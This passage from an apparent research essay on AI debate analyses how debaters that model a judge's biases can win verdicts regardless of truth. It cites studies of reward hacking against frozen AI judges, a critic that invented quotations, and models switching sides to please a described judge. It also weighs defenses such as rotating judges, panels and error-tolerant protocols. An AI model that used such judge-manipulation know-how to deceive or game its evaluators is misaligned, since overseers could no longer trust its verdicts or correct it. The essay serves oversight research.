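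These experiments did not measure a tailoring gain either, because they used one judge at a time, and pretending to be the judge might fool many AI models. But the experiments do show that premise 4 is false for a frozen AI judge. Kenton and colleagues expect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in it unless something is added to prevent this.

### Why human judges may be different

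Developers may rely mostly on AI judges, because people cannot quickly assess work that runs to millions of words. A debater facing a human judge would have far fewer verdicts to learn from. At 20 minutes per debate, one person would need about 52 hours to give the 155 verdicts in the comparison of statistics and examples. Identifying a preference half as strong would take more than 200 hours.

Human judges also change. They get tired, learn about the subject and become better at spotting familiar tricks, so old verdicts become less useful. Suppose judges' leanings differ by 10 points and only the last 50 verdicts are still relevant. The reliability of a debater's estimate would never exceed 50/75, or about 0.67. With 25 verdicts on statistics and 25 on examples, the debater would identify the judge's preference only about 71 percent of the time. But some traits may last for years. When Zheng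 and colleagues gave more weight to justices' recent opinions, their forecasts hardly improved.

People and AI models may also differ in what persuades them. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, where the AI judges consistently put it. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than by chance, so human judges may differ a great deal in which arguments they find convincing. That could give debaters more to gain from tailoring arguments to each judge, or it could mean that the graduates' choices were partly random.

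A person might also become suspicious after reading the same emphatic accusation in 20 debates, while a frozen AI judge would react to the twentieth as it did to the first. Suspicion protects judges better when they get feedback, because a judge who learns that a convincing argument was false can start to distrust similar ones. But AI debate is meant for questions whose answers people cannot easily check, so a human judge might fall for the same trick many times without finding out.

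## What happens when both debaters model the judge

The two sides in AI debate are usually copies of the same model, trained on the same verdicts, so both have roughly the same information about the judge. The number of wrong verdicts then depends mainly on whether this information helps the side defending the wrong answer more than the side defending the right one.

### A simple model of both sides

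Call the debater with the right answer the honest side and its opponent the dishonest side. Let *A* be truth's advantage, meaning the log-odds of a correct verdict when neither side models the judge. Let *h* and *d* be what the honest and dishonest sides gain by modeling the judge. Then:

log-odds of a correct verdict = *A* + *h* − *d*

Suppose *A* is 1, so that the judge is right 73 percent of the time without any modeling. If both sides gain equally, their gains cancel and the figure stays at 73 percent, however much each side knows. Something similar seems to happen in lawsuits when both sides remove the jurors most hostile to them. Unequal gains change the result:

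| Difference in gains | Log-odds of a correct verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side gains 0.5 more | 1.5 | 82% |
| Equal gains | 1.0 | 73% |
| Dishonest side gains 0.5 more | 0.5 | 62% |
| Dishonest side gains 1 more | 0 | 50% |
| Dishonest side gains 1.5 more | −0.5 | 38% |

The judge does worse than a coin toss once the dishonest side's extra gain exceeds truth's advantage.

Modeling the judge can raise a debater's win rate much more than it lowers the judge's accuracy. Suppose only one debater models the judge, gaining 1.5 whichever answer it defends, and it has the right answer half the time. It wins 92 percent of the debates in which it is right and 62 percent of those in which it is wrong. Its overall win rate rises from 50 to 77 percent, while the judge's accuracy falls from 73 to 65 percent. With a gain of 0.5, the debater wins 60 percent of its debates and the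 judge's accuracy falls by about one point.

Accuracy falls because a judge who is usually right has more room to get worse than to get better. For the same reason, the judge can still lose accuracy when the two sides' gains are equal only on average. If the honest side gains 1.5 more than the dishonest side in half of all debates and 1.5 less in the other half, the judge's accuracy is again 65 percent.

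If both debaters model the judge, truth's advantage could also shrink. A debater with 100 words who uses 50 to appeal to the judge's tastes has only 50 left for evidence. If *A* fell from 1 to 0.5 because both sides did this, the judge would be right 62 percent of the time, even though neither side modeled the judge better than the other.

### Which side gains more from knowing the judge

The dishonest debater may gain more from modeling the judge because it needs the judge to make a mistake. If a judge never checks arithmetic, a dishonest debater can hide a false total in a calculation. An honest debater that knows this can redo the sum for the judge, but this takes up space and only corrects the error.

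Making a misleading argument can also take less computation than refuting it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) studies debates that break a hard problem into simpler ones. In earlier versions, a dishonest debater could use a strategy that took little computation but that the honest debater could beat only by solving a practically impossible computing problem. The paper's new protocol lets the honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent, under certain assumptions about stability. Even then, the dishonest debater could still gain more from knowing the judge's weaknesses.

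The dishonest side might also have more arguments to choose from if the honest side kept to the truth. By the selection formula, choosing the best of 1,000 arguments gains about twice as much as choosing the best of 12. But the game doesn't force a debater with the right answer to argue honestly. That debater could also invent quotations, as the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues did. The judge might then reach the right verdict, but training would still reward the debater for misleading people.

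But the honest debater can point out what its opponent is doing. If both debaters know that a judge trusts confident language, the honest one can warn the judge when a confident claim has no evidence. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, an opposing critic largely prevented the solver from hacking the judge.

There is also some evidence that persuasive skill favors the truth. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The debaters argued about science-fiction stories that they could read and the judge could not. In the comparison with human judges, the debaters used best-of-16 sampling to choose their arguments. But they could quote from the story, so the honest side could often show the judge a supporting passage. The honest side might not have this advantage in a dispute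 that quotations can't settle.

Truth's advantage also seems to depend on how much the debaters know. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

None of these studies measured whether knowing a particular judge helps the honest or the dishonest side more. Researchers could test this by running debates on questions with known answers and giving the judge's past verdicts to both debaters, neither, only the honest one, or only the dishonest one. If truth's advantage were 1 and the dishonest side gained 0.5 more than the honest side from knowing the judge, they would need about 290 verdicts with both debaters informed and 290 with neither to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop in accuracy.

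### What debaters do with a judge's views

In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of 92 human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, although the debaters knew nothing about the judges. After the debate, 19 of the 54 judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to a wrong one.

Truth's advantage was still small. A judge who is right 57.6 percent of the time has log-odds of about 0.3, so an extra gain of 0.3 for the dishonest side would have reduced accuracy to 50 percent. This estimate treats all the judges alike, but their prior views made a large difference. Carro and colleagues also asked each judge a broader question, such as whether anyone had developed aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. Accuracy on the debated statement rose from 62 to 70 percent among judges who got the broader question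 right, and from 20 to 44 percent among those who got it wrong.

A debater that knew a judge's answer to the broader question could therefore have predicted the verdict better. But the debaters did not have these answers and could not choose which statement to defend.

In an earlier experiment, debaters did receive a description of the judge and could choose a side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, first recorded four language models' opinions on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They then told each model about a judge who would probably disagree with it and asked it to choose a side to defend. For example, the judge for a model that put duty ahead of retribution might be a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice.

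The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favor. Without information about the judge, they rarely chose a side that conflicted with their earlier opinions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

A debater that can choose which answer to defend has something like the advantage that trial consultants seek when they look for jurors who suit their case. It can pick the answer that suits the judge. In the example of ten judges who each always vote for the cautious answer or always for the bold one, a debater that knew only each judge's leaning would win every time by choosing the answer to match.

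If both debaters choose their answers this way, neither may defend the right one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. A design that lets both debaters agree with a mistaken judge would do badly on this measure. Developers can avoid the problem by assigning each debater an answer, as long as one of the answers is right.

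The 2025 experiment did not show whether switching sides helped the models win, because the experimenters told the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective rather than play the person they had described.

The models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the judge usually favored the same side of a question whichever debater defended it, and did so in 84.5 percent of its verdicts in one debate format. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, the sides they agreed with would have tended to win anyway. When another model compared individual arguments without being told which debater had written them, it rated those that contradicted the writer's own opinions as clearer and more relevant.

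### Why questions of value are hard to test

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so researchers cannot count the judge's errors. They can measure whether a debater wins more often when it knows the judge's values, but not whether those extra wins make the verdicts worse. In the simple model, they could observe how far the verdicts move but not which side is honest.

Even a large effect could have an innocent explanation. Suppose a debater tells a judge who cares about loyalty that a doctor should keep a promise to a dying patient because breaking it would betray the patient's trust. The debater may have exploited the judge's preference or explained a good reason in terms the judge understands, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone.

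Carro and colleagues wanted questions that had known answers and on which people already held beliefs, but they found that these requirements conflict. People hold strong beliefs about politically divisive topics, but questions about them often have no agreed answer. The study therefore used unfamiliar facts about science and technology, where people's beliefs were probably weaker and easier to correct. Debaters might gain more by modeling judges on political questions, where researchers would be less able to measure the harm.

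Researchers cannot avoid the problem by limiting debate to factual questions. Kenton and colleagues point out that nearly all tasks, including writing and open-ended research, involve some subjective judgment, and that a judge is often the only practical source of feedback developers have. Experiments can show whether judge modeling favors the dishonest side on factual questions, but the result may not carry over to disputes about values.

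### Rotating judges and hiding their identity

Developers can restore some of the limits that trial consultants face, most simply by rotating judges so that a debater rarely meets the same one. If judges' leanings differ by 10 percentage points, a debater that sees 1,000 verdicts from one judge can estimate that judge's leaning with a reliability of 0.98. If 100 judges split those debates evenly, the debater sees only ten verdicts from each, and the reliability falls to 0.29. Ten verdicts are also far fewer than the 155 the debater needed in the earlier example to learn whether a judge preferred statistics or examples.

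Rotating judges is less effective when the judges are AI models. All copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so they count as one judge. If a developer rotated ten different models through 100,000 training debates, the debater would still see 10,000 verdicts from each model.

If the same judge decides every debate, hiding the judge's identity doesn't stop a debater from adapting to that judge, because training rewards whatever persuades them. With many anonymous judges, the debater cannot link a verdict to earlier ones by the same judge, so it mostly learns what works on average. Developers would also have to hide the judges' past verdicts and written reasons, which might reveal who they are. If judges can ask questions during a debate, a debater might still recognize them by how they write.

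These measures also take useful information away from the honest side. In the simple model, they lower both *h* and *d*, so they improve accuracy only if *d* falls more than *h*. Rotation can also leave human judges with less practice at recognizing tricks, a disadvantage shared by jurors who serve only once.

### Panels of judges

Influencing one judge is less useful when a panel decides the debate. Suppose five judges vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way. One judge decides the outcome only if the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations, or 37.5 percent of the time. Raising one judge's chance of voting for a debater by 10 percentage points therefore raises that debater's chance of winning a majority by only 3.75 points.

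If the debater knows that the other four judges will split evenly, the same change raises its chance of winning by the full 10 points. For example, it might know from past verdicts that two judges always favor caution and two always favor boldness, so it could ignore those four and write for the fifth. A panel therefore protects better when the debater does not know how the judges lean.

A panel also limits tailoring if all its members read the same debate, because a debater facing both skeptics and sympathizers has to compromise. This protection disappears if the debater can write separately to each judge.

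Panels have the opposite effect on arguments that exploit a weakness all the judges share. This table compares raising one judge's chance of voting for the debater by 10 points with raising every judge's chance by 10 points, starting from an even chance each time:

| Judges on the panel | Gain in majority from moving one judge | Gain in majority from moving every judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
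| 3 | 5 points | 15 points |
| 5 | 3.75 points | 18 points |
| 7 | 3.1 points | 21 points |

A larger panel reduces the effect of one judge's quirks but increases the effect of a shared weakness, even when the judges vote separately. If every judge becomes slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, proposes diverse juries as a defense. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argues on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce this risk. It also predicts that larger juries will not help if their members share the same bias.

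Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and panels of AI models. After the experiments, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and answered separately. The majority answer was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. When confident judges were given more weight, the share rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Both final figures are higher than the 57.6 percent for the 92 single judges.

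Independent voting would account for most of the panels' advantage over single judges. In the three experiments these groups came from, individuals were right about 59 percent of the time after the debate, and three independent judges with that accuracy would have a correct majority about 63 percent of the time. With only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points, which is too large to establish that panels beat single judges. The results also don't show whether panels protect against judge modeling, because the debaters knew nothing about the judges.

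Weighting votes by confidence could give debaters another way to influence the result. In the 92-person experiment and the one with human group discussion, more confident people were more often right after a debate. But reading a single AI adviser's case raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate. A debater that learned to make judges confident could increase the weight of its supporters' votes.

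The AI panels illustrate the problem of shared errors. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues instructed two to start from a mistaken belief. The majority was right only 12 percent of the time, both before and after the debate. On panels of seven with four mistaken members, accuracy rose from 17 to 21 percent. The experimenters created this shared error, but copies of a model would also share any weakness from training.

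Discussion among the judges did not reliably help. When people discussed a debate in groups after reading it, their accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63 percent while their confidence rose. When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, the panel's accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Copies in the minority often switched to the majority's view, even when they had been right. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Judging with Many Minds* that having AI judges debate one another amplified their biases. So developers who use panels of identical judges should probably collect the votes without discussion.

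More varied panels did better. When Carro and colleagues used seven judges drawn from five AI models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. But they also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so they could not tell whether the variety of models or the variety of backgrounds caused the improvement. They did not test whether diverse AI panels would do well by voting without discussion.

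A panel can also require more than a simple majority. *When consensus acquits* describes a rule in the Mishnah, an ancient collection of Jewish law, that required a majority of one to acquit but two to convict. If an AI system's answer needed four votes from five undecided judges, shifting one judge's chance of voting yes by 10 points would shift the answer's chance of approval by only 2.5 points. But this panel would approve only 19 percent of answers, so a strict rule could also reject many correct ones.

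### Errors that judges share

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several sources of systematic human error, including individual prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Rotation and panels should help most with beliefs that differ from person to person. They help much less if every judge has trouble following a long calculation or finds the same slanted rhetoric convincing.

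In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving suggest designing the debate to tolerate such errors. In their setup, Alice tries to establish a statement and Bob tries to refute it, while a human answers some of the smaller questions the argument depends on. They assume that the human is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

Bob may then replace the human's answers to any set of questions up to that share. If Alice's case depends on human mistakes, Bob can correct them. Bob can also replace correct answers, so Alice can win only with an argument that survives any allowed set of replacements. In principle, this protects the result even when every human judge would make the same mistake.

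The protection depends on which questions the error rate covers. Suppose people are wrong about one in 1,000 of the questions they normally encounter. Debaters that model people well might steer the discussion until people are wrong about half of the questions that come up. Hilton and Irving acknowledge that a low error rate on ordinary questions would then not make debate safe. They could instead measure the error rate on questions that arise in debates, but people might be wrong about many of those.

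The rule could also block true statements. A commenter on the post pointed out that the questions relevant to any one dispute might be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could replace every answer Alice needed and still stay within the limit. This objection assumes that Bob chooses which answers to replace after learning what the debate is about.

Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose answers nobody can check. One suggestion in reply was to give a sample of questions to larger teams with more time and expertise. Another was to raise ε until debates stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. The second method would set ε to the largest error rate the debates could tolerate, but people's real error rate might be higher.

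Developers could also use judge modeling defensively. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal on an online forum, suggests building known human biases into the critic's training and using a statistical model of human judgment to reduce systematic error. The statistical model would separately estimate how well people distinguish true claims from false ones and how readily they accept claims in general. In the simple model, training the critic this way would increase *h* when the critic is right. But a critic defending a wrong answer could use the same knowledge, so developers would have to reward the critic for correct verdicts as well as for winning.

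Tests with fixed statements may underestimate the danger from errors that judges share. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters statements written in advance, so they measured judges' average performance across those topics. Voudouris, Witte and Akata say it is crucial that debate also work on the worst claims a debater could find. A panel that is right about 99 topics and wrong about one is 99% accurate on average, but a debater that can choose the topic can exploit the one the panel gets wrong.
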